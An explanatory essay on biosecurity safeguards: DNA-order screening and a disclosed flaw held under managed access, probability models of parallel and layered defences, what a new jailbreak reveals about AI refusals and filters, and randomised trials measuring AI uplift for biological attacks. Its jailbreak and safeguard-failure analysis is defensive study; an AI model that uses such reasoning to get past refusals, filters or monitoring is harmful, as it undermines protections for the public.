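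A narrower bill, the Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act, has got further. The House passed it in July, and it reached a Senate committee on 21 July, according to BillTrack50. It would authorise $5 million a year from 2027 to 2031 for NIST's work on screening, which would partly address Endy's concern, but it wouldn't require any company to screen orders.

Elsewhere, IFP reports that Britain has made compulsory screening a priority, the European Union has included it in a proposed biotechnology law, and New Zealand has introduced legislation. China has more suppliers than any of these places, with about 33% of the companies that make gene-length DNA, compared with 25% in the United States and 11% in the EU.

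### Keeping the data back

The researchers also had to decide how much to publish. The Tech reports that Greg McKelvey, then the biosecurity lead at the White House's National Security Council, saw the paper at the 2023 workshop and advised against distributing it. The group worked on the updates before publishing. They then described the flaw and the results openly but put the sensitive data and some of the methods under *managed access*, meaning that only vetted people can get them.

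IBBIS, a biosecurity organisation in Geneva, handles the requests. Applicants explain who they are and why they want the material, and more hazardous material has stricter conditions. The group used IBBIS again for the data from its 2026 follow-up.

An attacker could already get the design tools, so keeping the variants secret doesn't stop him from making his own. The list of which variants each screening tool missed is more valuable to him, because without it he would have to test variants by placing real orders, each of which might be reported. Managed access suits this list unusually well, because the developers who need it to improve their screening software are few and can easily prove who they are.

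Because access to the data is restricted, an independent scientist who doubts the 97% figure can't check it without permission. Tessa Alexanian, a co-author of the study, worked at IBBIS, which controls access and has its own screening tool, so IBBIS had an interest in both the paper and the market. This is a reason to have outsiders review refusals, though it isn't evidence of unfair treatment. The restriction also protects the data only while they are hard to reproduce.

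### Which premises held?

The first premise, that an easier route existed, was true in 2025 and is still true in December 2026. Some companies don't screen orders, and the new American policy isn't fully in effect and won't cover private buyers even when it is.

An outsider with private money could use that route, but a scientist at a university that buys only from approved suppliers would find it harder, because an order elsewhere might attract attention. A disguised sequence could be that scientist's only option. The new policy will put many more scientists in this position, although most of them have no wish to harm anyone.

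The premise that attackers would prefer the easier route already had good support when the paper came out in *Science*. By then the NIST-led team had found that redesigning a protein could stop it from working, and the updated software had removed much of the advantage of a redesign. The harder test in 2026 suggests that the premise still holds, but this could change. Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian (2026) warn in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* that AI agents may make many current screening procedures inadequate without further updates. They work for Sentinel Bio, which funds DNA screening, so their admission that screening might become less useful than they had hoped deserves some weight.

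It was already doubtful in 2025 that the easier route would stay open, because that year's presidential order called for stricter and more verifiable screening. The route will now close to federally funded buyers on a set date, but it will stay open to everyone else until Congress or another government acts.

Evidence is scarcest on whether the technique can be combined with others. Someone with a laboratory job can already pass the customer check, so a redesigned sequence could give him the one thing he lacks, a way past the sequence check. Testing only the sequence check, or only the customer check, would miss this combination.

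The flaw probably added very little risk in 2025, and spending money to fix it would have been a mistake if that money could have persuaded more companies to screen orders. But some of the people best placed to fix the software couldn't have written a law anyway, and because of their work, the new policy won't begin by certifying tools with a known flaw. The Nuclear Threat Initiative now wants Congress to have NIST test screening services against AI-designed sequences, which would show whether the fix still works as the design tools improve.

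## Is one weakness worth fixing while others stay open?

The developers of DNA-screening software repaired it while some DNA companies still did no screening. Defenders can often close one gap while others stay open, and somebody will object that attackers can use those instead. Whether that makes the repair pointless depends on how the weaknesses are related.

Routes are *in parallel* if an attacker needs only one of them, like two doors into the same room. Safeguards are *in series* if he has to get past all of them, like a fence, a door and a safe. With two parallel doors, "there is another way in" means that a thief can get the goods without using the first door. With a fence, it may mean only that the fence has a second hole, and a thief who crawls through it still has to get past the door and the safe.

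### Two bad doors

Suppose the warehouse owner also has a shed with two doors, and a thief can get through each one 90% of the time. A thief who fails at one door tries the other. If the two attempts are independent, both doors hold only 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time, so the thief gets in 99% of the time.

Now she makes one door impassable. The thief can still use the other, so his chance falls from 0.99 to 0.9. When she repairs the second door, his chance falls to zero. The second repair lowers his chance ten times as much as the first, whichever door she starts with.

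Say a break-in would cost her $10,000, each repair costs $3,000, and she expects one thief. Either repair alone would save her an average of $900, which is less than it costs, but the two together would cost $6,000 and save an average of $9,900. An adviser who assessed each door separately, assuming that the other would stay as it was, would wrongly reject both repairs.

The harm here is close to *overdetermined*, meaning it has several causes, each sufficient on its own, so removing any one would not have prevented it. After a theft through the front door, the carpenter who fitted it can truthfully say that the thief would probably have got in at the back. If the next thief does come in at the back, the carpenter who fitted that door can offer the same excuse.

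More doors make the first repair look even worse. If the thief will try every route, repairing route i lowers his chance of success by

pᵢ × the product of (1 − pⱼ) over all the other routes j

With five such doors, the first repair saves the owner 90 cents and the last saves $9,000. Herley points out that if a defender has to block every attack, almost any single measure is worth nothing. He quotes the computer scientist Butler Lampson: "There's no resting place on the road to perfection." But Herley considers this a poor description of most internet users, who rarely face such a persistent attacker.

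His objection matters for the shed because the figures are for a thief who would try both doors. If he instead picks one at random and gives up if it holds, the first repair lowers his chance of success from 0.9 to 0.45, and the second lowers it to zero. Each repair then saves $4,500 and is worth buying on its own.

Against the determined thief, whether the owner should make the first repair depends on how likely she is to make the second. The first repair loses her $2,100 if she stops there, but the second would then gain her $6,000. She should start if the chance of finishing is above 2,100 ÷ 6,000, or 35%. If the doors belonged to two tenants, neither would pay $3,000 to save $900 unless each trusted the other to do the same.

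The money may also be better spent elsewhere. An *attack graph*, which is related to the attack trees described earlier, maps how an intruder can move from one weakness to the next. *Integrating Network and Attack Graphs for Service-Centric Impact Analysis* (2025) simulated repairing the flaws in a network one at a time. Repairing flaws used early in an attack generally helped more than repairing those used later, because it often closed several paths at once, but some parts of the network needed several repairs. If both shed doors open onto the same yard, a $3,000 gate that nobody can pass saves the owner the full $9,900.

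### Dividing the credit

If different builders repaired the two doors, the owner might want to know how much each contributed to the improvement. Crediting the first with 0.09 and the second with 0.9 would reward the second builder just for arriving later. The *Shapley value*, a method from game theory, averages each repair's contribution over every possible order. Each door comes first in half the orders, so each gets (0.09 + 0.9) ÷ 2 = 0.495, and the two shares add up to the total improvement of 0.99.

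Wei and Wei (2025), in *An Anchor-and-Propagate Scheme for Certified O(n²) Computation of Shapley Vectors*, give a formula for exactly this kind of system, in which independent parts each have their own probability and any one is enough:

φᵢ = pᵢ ∫₀¹ ∏(1 − pⱼt) dt, with the product over all j other than i

For two doors, the front door's share is p₁ × (1 − p₂/2) and the back door's is p₂ × (1 − p₁/2). If the back door let thieves through only 20% of the time, the front door's share would be 0.81 and the back door's 0.11, out of a total of 0.92.

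The Shapley value is a fair way to split a bill or a bonus, but a bad way to decide which repairs to buy. In the original shed, no repair ever lowers the risk by the Shapley value of 0.495. An owner who paid to repair one door because of that figure would expect to save $4,950 but would save $900.

### What nuclear engineers measure

Nuclear engineers have a related problem, because a power station has many safety features and they need to know which ones deserve the most attention. Vesely, Davis and colleagues (1983), in *Measures of Risk Importance and Their Applications*, defined two measures for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. As ratios, they are

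risk reduction worth = present risk ÷ risk if the feature never failed

risk achievement worth = risk if the feature always failed ÷ present risk

The first helps engineers choose what to improve, and the second helps them choose what to maintain. A score of 1 means the change would make no difference.

Each shed door has a risk reduction worth of 0.99 ÷ 0.9 = 1.1 and a risk achievement worth of 1 ÷ 0.99, or about 1.01. Each door looks unimportant on both measures, even though the two together account for all the risk. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *Importance Measures Derived from Probabilistic Risk Assessments* (2000) warned regulators about this. Engineers usually calculate the scores for individual components, but a group can matter a great deal even when no single component does.

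The committee also warned that an analysis that leaves out causes such as fires or human mistakes distorts the scores. Someone who has never noticed the shed's back door would calculate that repairing the front door removes all the risk.

A low risk achievement worth can also be a bad sign, because it may mean the feature already fails often. High scores go to reliable features with no backup. Vrbanić, Basić and Samanta (2018), in *Basic Relation between RAW and RRW*, show that the score can't exceed 1 divided by the feature's chance of failure. A door that fails 90% of the time can't score above 1.11, because the present risk already includes nearly all the harm its failure could do.

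### Three safeguards in a row

Suppose a thief has to get past a fence, a door and a safe, and each lets through one thief in ten. If their failures are independent, one thief in a thousand gets past all three. If the safe stops locking, one in a hundred does.

| | Shed with two bad doors | Fence, door and safe |
|---|---|---|
| Present chance that a thief succeeds | 0.99 | 0.001 |
| Chance if one part never failed | 0.9 | 0 |
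| Chance if one part always failed | 1 | 0.01 |
| Risk reduction worth of one part | 1.1 | No upper limit |
| Risk achievement worth of one part | About 1.01 | 10 |

The broken safe is easy to ignore because its owner may see no change for years. If ten thieves a year try to rob her, she can expect one to succeed every hundred years if the safe works and every ten years if it is broken. Either way, she will probably lose nothing next year. If no thieves are trying, her expected loss is zero whether or not the safe works, but the first thief who does try will be ten times as likely to succeed if it is broken.

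When one safeguard fails, the other two still hold the thief's chance to one in a hundred, and people also use this to excuse the failure. But whoever looks after the fence can make the same excuse by pointing to the door and the safe. If two of the three safeguards lapse for this reason, one thief in ten gets through.

Adding a mediocre safeguard can reduce risk as much as improving an existing one. Vrbanić and colleagues consider a system with a single safety feature that fails 10% of the time. Engineers can cut the system's chance of failure to 5% either by improving that feature or by adding a second one that fails half the time. But if the original feature then breaks, the system with one feature always fails, while the system with two still works half the time.

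### When the holes line up

The psychologist James Reason compared safeguards in series to slices of Swiss cheese. The holes in each slice stand for that safeguard's weaknesses. *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* describes the holes as opening and closing at random, so an accident happens when they line up and a hazard passes through every slice.

That picture comes from the study of accidents, and it understates the risk when someone is trying to cause harm. A hospital's mistakes get past its checks by chance, but a thief can watch the warehouse for a month, learn when the door is weakest, and wait until the safe is open for stocktaking. Safeguards that each stop nine in ten careless thieves may stop far fewer patient ones.

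The multiplication also fails if one cause can defeat several safeguards at once. Suppose the caretaker has the keys to the fence, the door and the safe, and one thief in a hundred manages to bribe him. Each of the other 99 still has a one-in-a-thousand chance, so the overall chance is 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.001, or about 1.1%. That is eleven times the 0.1% found by multiplying. Adding a fourth safeguard of the same quality would lower the chance only to 1.01% if the caretaker had that key too.

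Reason's model allows for this. *How Metaphors of Organizational Accidents and Their Graphical Representations* explains that some holes are *active failures*, such as a worker's mistake, and others are *latent failures*, such as a bad management decision or a flawed design. Giving one man all the keys is a latent failure that affects every slice, whereas a worker's mistake usually affects only one. An inspector who tests each lock in turn won't find anything wrong.

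### What does one more jailbreak show?

AI companies train their models to refuse dangerous requests, and a *jailbreak* is a prompt that gets a model to answer them anyway. A company that already knows of a hundred jailbreaks could reasonably wonder what it would learn from one more.

A user needs only one working jailbreak to get past a model's refusals. If a hundred prompts already produce a particular dangerous answer, another prompt that produces the same answer gives the user nothing new, and blocking any single prompt barely helps. But several prompts can exploit the same weakness, and fixing that weakness stops all of them. Prompts that exploit a different weakness would still work.

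So it matters whether the latest jailbreak is a new instance of a known failure or the first of a new class. A practical test is whether the repair planned for the known jailbreaks would also stop the new one. Suppose a hundred known prompts share one cause, the new prompt has a different cause, and each cause independently gives an attacker a 90% chance of success. Retraining the model against the first cause disables 100 of the 101 prompts but lowers the attacker's chance only from 99% to 90%. The new prompt added just 9 percentage points before the retraining, but it accounts for all the risk that remains.

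Which safeguards the prompt gets past also matters, because the model's refusals may not be the only ones. A company can run a separate filter over questions and answers, and watch accounts for signs of misuse. If a prompt gets past the refusals but the filter catches it, the user gets no dangerous answer. A prompt that gets past both deserves attention even if hundreds of others already get past the refusals. It may also show that both safeguards fail for the same reason, for instance because the company trained the filter on the same examples as the model.

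Some evidence suggests that the later safeguards help. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *People Are Trying to Misuse AI. That's Exactly Why Safeguards Matter* discusses Anthropic's September 2026 report on misuse of its models, which included several attempts at worrying biological research. Anthropic said it had disrupted the activity in each case and used what it learned to strengthen its defences. The report covers only the attempts that Anthropic noticed, so it can't show what share of all attempts got through.

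Watching accounts also limits how often someone can try. If a user can make 100 independent attempts against three safeguards that together let through one attempt in a thousand, his chance of at least one success is 9.5%. If one safeguard fails and one attempt in a hundred gets through, his chance rises to 63%. But if the company bans him after five attempts, his chance is only 4.9% with that safeguard still broken. In this example the ban reduces the risk more than the repair would, as long as he can't open another account.

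Studying new jailbreaks also helps a company estimate how many remain to be found. If testers discover a new class every week with no more effort than before, attackers probably can too, and the company should assume that its refusals are weak however many prompts it has blocked. If each new class takes testers longer to find than the last, the repairs are making the model harder to attack. The company won't learn which is happening if it dismisses every new jailbreak because others exist.

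None of this helps with a model that the attacker runs himself. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) says companies must keep hardening their safeguards, but that this isn't sufficient, partly because of open models. If an attacker can do what he wants with an open model, he doesn't need to get past any of a company's safeguards.

### Nine layers against a biological attack

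Biosecurity experts often recommend a series of safeguards, because an attacker has to get information, obtain materials and do laboratory work before releasing anything. At a meeting described by the Federation of American Scientists (2026), experts agreed on the value of layered safeguards for both AI and biology, including controls on AI models and checks on orders for synthetic DNA.

ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026), a news article from October, describes a nine-layer plan based on a report that the research organisation RAND published in August. The report covers only attacks at least roughly ten times as severe as the COVID-19 pandemic and concentrates on preventing a release. Owens (2026) reports in *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* that the nine measures would restrict access to dangerous information, make materials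 harder to get, detect signs of misuse and deter people from trying.

Multiplying nine probabilities together would be a mistake, because different attackers face different obstacles. RAND's analysts sorted possible attackers into six types, from a poorly resourced individual or small group to a state whose science is close to America's. Lack of information or materials may stop a lone attacker. A state can mostly supply its own, but it is easier to deter because it has more to fear from retaliation. Some ideologically driven groups are fairly easy to disrupt but hard to deter.

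Suppose each kind of defence stops nine in ten of the attackers it affects. A lone attacker faces controls on information, controls on materials and efforts to detect him, so his chance of success is one in a thousand. A state that can avoid all of these faces only deterrence, so its chance is one in ten. If the controls on materials are lost, the lone attacker becomes ten times as likely to succeed, but the state's chance doesn't change. Whether a defence is worth repairing therefore depends on which attackers it was stopping.

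Progress in AI may also weaken several of these layers at once, including the controls on information and on materials, because AI can substitute for a specialist adviser and protein design tools can produce sequences that DNA screening misses. The layers can also help one another. ScholarPeer reports that RAND wants AI companies, DNA suppliers and government agencies to pool their warning signs, because events that each look like noise to one organisation might form a pattern when combined.

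Nobody knows the actual probabilities. The Federation of American Scientists reports that uncertain data and the hands-on skill laboratory work requires make it hard to measure how much AI helps, and therefore hard to design safeguards that will last. The case for layered safeguards therefore relies more on the structure of the problem than on figures.

In *Newly created viruses are a warning*, Steph Guerra (2026), the RAND report's lead author, argues for having the layers in place before AI-enabled bioweapons become clearly advanced or, worse, demonstrably effective. According to ScholarPeer, several of the nine measures would be weaker if the United States acted alone, and the hardest would take more than four years to build. A government that waited for the first attack before starting could therefore spend years after it without some of these measures.

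### The cost of fixing everything

Defenders can't afford to repair every weakness anyone finds, even if all this seems to justify it. Herley argues that when money is limited, people will neglect some attacks whether they plan to or not, so they should choose which ones. He would address attacks that clearly succeed before those with weaker evidence.

Each added layer also blocks some honest people's requests, and these mistakes add up. Suppose a filter wrongly blocks 1% of legitimate biology questions. Three such filters with independent errors would block about 3%, or nearly 30,000 out of every million. The company benefits from layers because an attacker's small chances of getting past each filter are multiplied together, but its customers face roughly the sum of the filters' mistakes.

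Fixing a weakness can also hinder medical research. Owens reported in August that Anthropic did not offer protein design and some other biology abilities for general use in its most capable model, although the same abilities help scientists develop medicines. RAND's proposal to restrict sensitive biological data could slow research too. Guerra proposes several levels of access so that legitimate scientists can still use the data most open to misuse, though they would have to apply and wait.

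A defender can sometimes strengthen an existing layer instead of adding another. *Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure AI Development* (2026) recommends several measures for AI in biology, including making sure existing protections for materials and equipment are enforced. That burdens honest scientists less than new rules would, since they should already be following the existing ones.

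Fixing a rare problem can also delay an urgent repair. Say thieves steal 10 televisions a month through one door and 1 a month through another, and the owner's only builder needs a month to secure each door. If the builder starts with the busy door, the owner loses 11 televisions in the first month and 1 in the second, for a total of 12. If the builder starts with the quiet door, the owner loses 11 and then 10, for a total of 21.

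### Which repair should come first?

With parallel routes, the owner should usually start with the one that is easiest for attackers, provided that they are using it and that a good number of them will give up once it is closed. This is also the safer choice if her money might run out, because it stops some thefts even if she never closes the second route.

The order can change if the repairs take different amounts of time. If the quiet door needs only a day's work, the builder should fix it first. Delaying the busy door by a day means a third of a television stolen on average, while leaving the quiet door until the busy one is finished means a whole one stolen. The general rule is to divide the number of thefts each repair would prevent by the time it takes, and start with the repair that scores highest. If a second builder is free but can't work on the busy door, he should start on the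 quiet one at once.

Making the cheapest repair first is a poor rule if all the thieves will move to the other door. The owner then has to decide about the doors together, as she did with the shed, and either commit to repairing both or look for a gate that blocks both.

With safeguards in series, she should look for the improvement that is cheapest for her to make. The thief's overall chance is the product of his chances of getting past each safeguard, so halving any one of them halves the total. Cutting the share of thieves who get past the fence from 50% to 25% does as much good as cutting the share who get past the safe from 10% to 5%, and is probably easier. But if the caretaker still has all three keys, she should start by taking two of them away, because that costs almost nothing and a better fence or safe won't stop a thief who has bribed him.

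## How do biosecurity trials measure what AI adds?

Anyone choosing among safeguards against a biological attack needs some idea of how much AI helps the attacker. Since 2024, researchers have tried to measure this by giving some people an AI model and others only the internet, then comparing what the two groups can do. Most earlier studies had no internet-only group.

### Six steps for checking a claimed danger

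Kapoor and colleagues published a framework in February 2024 for judging whether openly downloadable models add to the risk of misuse. It has six steps:

1. Identify the threat, including who the attackers are, what resources they have and how they would carry out the attack.
2. Describe the risk that already exists without these models.
3. Describe the defences that already exist.
4. Look for evidence of marginal risk, meaning what the models add to the risk in step 2 after the defences in step 3 have done their work.
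5. Ask how easily defenders could respond to whatever is new.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

For example, a scam email written by AI still has to get past the filters that stop scam emails written by people. An analyst who skipped the third step would count every convincing AI email as a new danger.

Kapoor and colleagues applied the framework to seven studies of different kinds of misuse and judged the analysis incomplete in six. The one on biological weapons, by Gopal and others in 2023, identified its threat clearly. But it didn't discuss how someone might attempt the same attack without AI, or compare the model's answers with what was already on the internet. A study with gaps like these can't show by itself that the model added any risk, though Kapoor and colleagues stressed that the gaps don't make the study wrong.

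The framework can also produce alarming results. When Kapoor and colleagues applied it to fake sexual images of real people, they concluded that open models already added considerable risk, because the models made such images much easier for non-experts to produce and there was no good defence.

### How an uplift trial works

Suppose someone sells an AI tutor for lock-picking, and the warehouse owner wants to know what it adds to the videos already online. She recruits 100 beginners and randomly assigns 50 to use the tutor plus the internet and 50 to use the internet alone. If the beginners chose their own group, the keenest might all pick the tutor, and she couldn't tell whether the tutor or their enthusiasm made the difference. After a week, each beginner tries to open the lock in front of a judge who doesn't know which group they were in.

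In the tutor group, 15 of the 50 succeed, or 30%, and in the internet group, 10 succeed, or 20%. She can report the effect as a difference of 10 percentage points or as a ratio of 1.5. The ratio can sound dramatic when success is rare, since an increase from 2% to 3% also gives a ratio of 1.5.

Chance alone could produce a gap like this, because one group may happen to include more people with nimble fingers. A 95% *confidence interval* shows how much room there is for chance. It comes from a method that would capture the true effect in about 95 of 100 repeated trials. For the difference between two groups it is roughly

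10 points ± 1.96 × √(0.3 × 0.7 / 50 + 0.2 × 0.8 / 50) ≈ 10 ± 17 points

So the tutor may have lowered the success rate by as much as 7 points or raised it by as much as 27. Because the interval includes zero, researchers would call the result "not statistically significant". They often also report a *p-value*, the probability of a gap at least this large if the tutor made no difference. A result usually counts as significant if its p-value is below 0.05.

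With 500 people in each group and the same success rates, the interval would shrink to between 5 and 15 points, and the owner could be fairly confident that the tutor helps. A trial's *power* is its chance of detecting a real effect. If the tutor raises success from 20% to 30%, a trial with 100 people will show a significant difference only about one time in five, while a trial with 1,000 will show one about 95% of the time. A small trial that shows no significant difference is therefore weak evidence that there is no effect.

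### Planning an attack on paper

In the first trials, people wrote plans, which is cheaper and safer than doing laboratory work. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) describes a RAND exercise that used the language models of summer 2023. Twelve teams of three researchers played attackers in four scenarios, one involving a doomsday cult. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, and the other two each had a different AI model as well. Teams had seven weeks to produce a plan, with up to 80 hours of work per person.

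Experts gave each plan two scores from 1 to 9, one for its biology and one for its practical side. The researchers then took the geometric mean of the two scores, which is the square root of their product. A plan with a 9 and a 1 gets 3 instead of the ordinary average of 5, because good logistics can't make up for unworkable biology.

The internet-only teams averaged 3.52 and the teams with AI averaged 3.30 (p = 0.64). None of the plans was good enough to work. But only four teams went without AI, and the published statistics imply a 95% interval of about −1.2 to +0.8 points for the difference AI made, so the exercise could easily have missed a moderate effect in either direction.

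Who was on a team seemed to matter more than whether it had AI. RAND added three teams with different backgrounds, all with an AI model. Two that knew little about biology or AI came last and third from last among the 15 teams. The third, which was skilled at jailbreaking, came first with a score of 5.24. However, fewer experts scored its plan, and they skipped the group discussion that lowered the other teams' scores by more than half a point on average. Mouton and colleagues credited this team's success to careful reading of scientific papers rather than to the model.

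One of the two models also refused to answer many detailed questions, so its users went back to the internet. The exercise therefore tested the models with their safeguards in place, and its result may not apply to a model without them.

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a larger trial from the same month, January 2024. OpenAI recruited 50 biologists with PhDs and 50 students, gave them all internet access, and gave half of each group access to GPT-4 as well. Participants completed five written tasks covering different stages of making a biological weapon. OpenAI knew of only one earlier study, RAND's, that had compared a language model with existing sources of information.

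On a 10-point scale, access to GPT-4 raised average accuracy by 0.88 for the experts and 0.25 for the students. OpenAI reported that neither gain was statistically significant after it corrected for the number of comparisons it made. Someone who makes 20 comparisons with the usual cut-off of 0.05 can expect one false alarm even if there are no real effects, so researchers who make many comparisons use a stricter cut-off for each. OpenAI noted that the difference in accuracy would have been significant if it had tested only total accuracy.

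The stricter cut-off reduces false alarms but misses more real effects. OpenAI pointed out that this may be the wrong trade-off for a safety test, where missing a real danger can do far more harm than a false alarm. Walsh (2024) argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that neither study was conclusive and that both were more useful as guides to designing better studies.

By contrast, Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes trials in which people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those who could use Claude Opus 4 with its safeguards removed scored much higher than those with only the internet, and their plans had substantially fewer critical failures.

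Anthropic presented this as an update to RAND's result, since models had improved a great deal in two years. That probably explains part of the difference, but the RAND teams had also struggled with refusals, which Anthropic's participants didn't face. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) reports that Anthropic's groups were small, with 8 to 10 people each, and that the consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. It lists no such trial for six other leading developers, apparently leaving out OpenAI's older one with GPT-4.

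### Moving into the laboratory

An attack takes more than a good plan, and researchers had little evidence on whether AI would help someone carry one out. They did have *benchmarks*, which are fixed sets of questions for testing models. According to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists at solving laboratory problems in their own specialties.

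Benchmarks test the model alone, usually with expert-written questions. A beginner may not know what to ask, or may not notice when an answer is wrong. *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) introduces a review of hundreds of papers. The review is mainly about how far benchmark results are from an estimate of real-world risk.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a direct test of beginners, the largest trial of its kind in a physical laboratory. The research organisation Active Site ran it from June to August 2025 with 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had little or no laboratory experience. Active Site randomly gave 77 of them access to the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and gave the other 76 the internet alone. The models ran without the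 filters that normally block dangerous answers.

The participants worked in the laboratory for up to 39 sessions of four hours each. Their five tasks together resembled the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence, and nobody taught them how to do them. The staff who assessed their samples didn't know which group they came from. The main question, which the researchers had registered in advance, was how many people would complete the three core tasks.

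| | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks, as the researchers assumed when planning | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| All three core tasks, as experts and skilled forecasters predicted | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| All three core tasks, actual result | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Growing cells, everyone | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Growing cells, regular attenders only | 79.7% | 62.5% |

Only four people with AI and five without it completed the core tasks. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. These results are consistent with the models having cut the success rate by three-quarters or multiplied it by more than two and a half.

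The researchers had chosen the number of participants expecting far more people to succeed. Hong and colleagues calculated afterwards that, with so few successes, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

Other measures leaned in favour of AI. People with AI were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, and they grew cells successfully about six days earlier. Hong and colleagues also combined the tasks in an analysis they had not planned in advance, and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Active Site writes in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, its own account of the trial, that the result gives "some confidence there was not a large effect" on the whole sequence.

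That seems a fair reading for beginners using mid-2025 models, but it is far from showing that the models made no difference.

### Why didn't the models help more?

Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any AI model. Over the eight weeks, the people with AI came to think it was helping them less, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped. One explanation is that laboratory work depends on skills that are hard to put into words, and another is that the models gave bad advice.

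In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) looked for an explanation in the participants' conversations and notebooks. They work for the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, which did the reanalysis with RAND. They concentrated on DNA assembly, the only task in which the AI group was behind at the final step. Before doing any practical work, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a collection, a problem that a computer can solve.

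The researchers originally counted 56 of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials as having requested the right ones. Only 12 of them went on to finish the task, so the other 44 appeared to have known what to do but failed at the practical work.

But many of the 56 had requested several pieces, only some of which were right. The notebooks showed that 27 of the 60 had used the wrong combination in their last attempt, and four more had used the wrong method. That left 29 people who could have succeeded. Since 12 did, the success rate for the practical work may have been as high as 41% (12 of 29) instead of 21% (12 of 56).

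If all 60 had received and followed correct advice, and had then succeeded at the same rate, about 25 would have finished instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because the people who spotted the right answer may also have been better at laboratory work. Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge they can't know how the others would have done. Still, much of what looked like a lack of manual skill was a mistake made before the laboratory work began.

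Rodriguez and colleagues also report that 2026 models no longer make several of the important mistakes that 2025 models made, and cope much better with badly written questions. They expect future trials to find more uplift. The forecast is reasonable, but it is based on tests of the models' answers, and better answers had already failed once to produce the expected results. Only another trial with people can show how much the improvement helps in a laboratory.

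### Is hands-on skill the real barrier?

*Tacit knowledge* is skill that people pick up through practice and find hard to explain. An experienced biologist may see at a glance that cells are unhealthy without being able to explain exactly how they can tell. Sceptics of AI risk argue that a chatbot can't pass on this knowledge, so a beginner with perfect instructions would still fail. The low success rate in the Active Site trial seems to support them, as does participants' preference for YouTube, where they could watch someone do the work.

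In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, a reply from SecureBio in October, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) object mainly that “tacit knowledge” covers skills of very different difficulty. Basic techniques take days to learn with supervision and weeks without. Learning to follow a long procedure in the right order takes weeks to months. Learning to diagnose a failure that nobody has documented can take years.

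Jia and colleagues accept that the last kind of skill is a real barrier, but not to every attack. They think the simplest kinds of biological misuse need only the basic skills. Many people already have those skills. American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and related subjects in 2022, and about 7,500 students, including high-schoolers, compete each year in iGEM, a contest in which teams engineer living things.

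These numbers show that many people can learn laboratory work, but most of them had teachers, equipment and colleagues. Participants in the Active Site trial had equipment but no teachers, which is closer to the situation of someone who has to work in secret.

The trial's results partly support each side. More than half of the internet-only group learned to grow cells without help from a person or an AI model, although experts had expected this to be hard because it depends on tacit knowledge. Similarly, in a 2024 Anthropic pilot study, all eight participants did surprisingly well at basic laboratory tasks whether or not they had Claude. But only about one in 17 people in the Active Site trial completed all three core tasks, so being able to learn each skill doesn't mean someone can combine them.

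The disagreement is therefore about which skills a particular attack requires. If it needs only basic skills, a lack of tacit knowledge won't stop a determined person for long, and good advice from AI could determine whether they succeed. If it needs judgement that takes years to develop, AI would have to supply that judgement, which is harder to test with beginners in an eight-week trial.

### From "no significant uplift" to "no added risk"

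Trials that found no significant uplift don't establish that AI adds nothing to the danger, although people often cite them as evidence of this. The argument has several gaps. The first is that the intervals around the trials' estimates are wide, so the trials could have missed a real effect.

To show that an effect is small, researchers have to decide in advance how large an effect would matter, then show that the entire interval lies below that size. Suppose the warehouse owner could tolerate a rise of 10 points in lock-picking success. Her trial with 100 beginners couldn't rule out a larger rise, because the interval ran up to 27 points. Even if exactly 20% of each group had succeeded, she would have needed about 123 people in each group to rule out a rise of 10 points.

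Biology has no agreed threshold for how much added help from AI would matter. OpenAI said in 2024 that it wasn't clear how much more access to information would be dangerous. The acceptable amount also depends on how much harm a successful attack would do. Suppose 200 people will each make one attempt at a catastrophic attack over the next decade, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is about 2%. If AI makes each attempt 1.4 times as likely to succeed, that rises to about 2.8%. No trial with 153 people could detect the change in each person's chances, but most governments would want to know that the chance of a catastrophe had risen by 0.8 percentage points.

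This calculation also assumes that the number of attackers stays the same. A trial that assigns everyone a task can't measure how many more people would attempt an attack because a model was available.

The results also become outdated quickly. Four new leading models came out while the Active Site trial was running, and the researchers published their results six months after it ended. METR calls this a basic mismatch, because a careful trial takes many weeks while a company usually has a few weeks at most between finishing a model and planning its release. The Active Site trial needed four people for over a year and cost $1.9 million. METR, whose account comes from one of the trial's researchers, thinks the shortage of skilled staff is a bigger obstacle than the money.

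An average can also hide large benefits to a few people. If the lock-picking tutor were useless to 98 of every 100 beginners but guaranteed success for the other two, the average success rate would rise only from 20% to 21.6%, and the owner's trial would almost certainly miss the increase. If those two were also the most likely to become burglars, she could learn little about her risk from the average.

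In the Active Site trial, each person's use of AI ranged from almost none to 1.4 million tokens, but heavier users were no more likely to succeed at growing cells. This suggests that heavy users weren't getting a large benefit. However, people who use a model a lot don't necessarily use it well, and 40% of the group never uploaded a picture for the model to examine.

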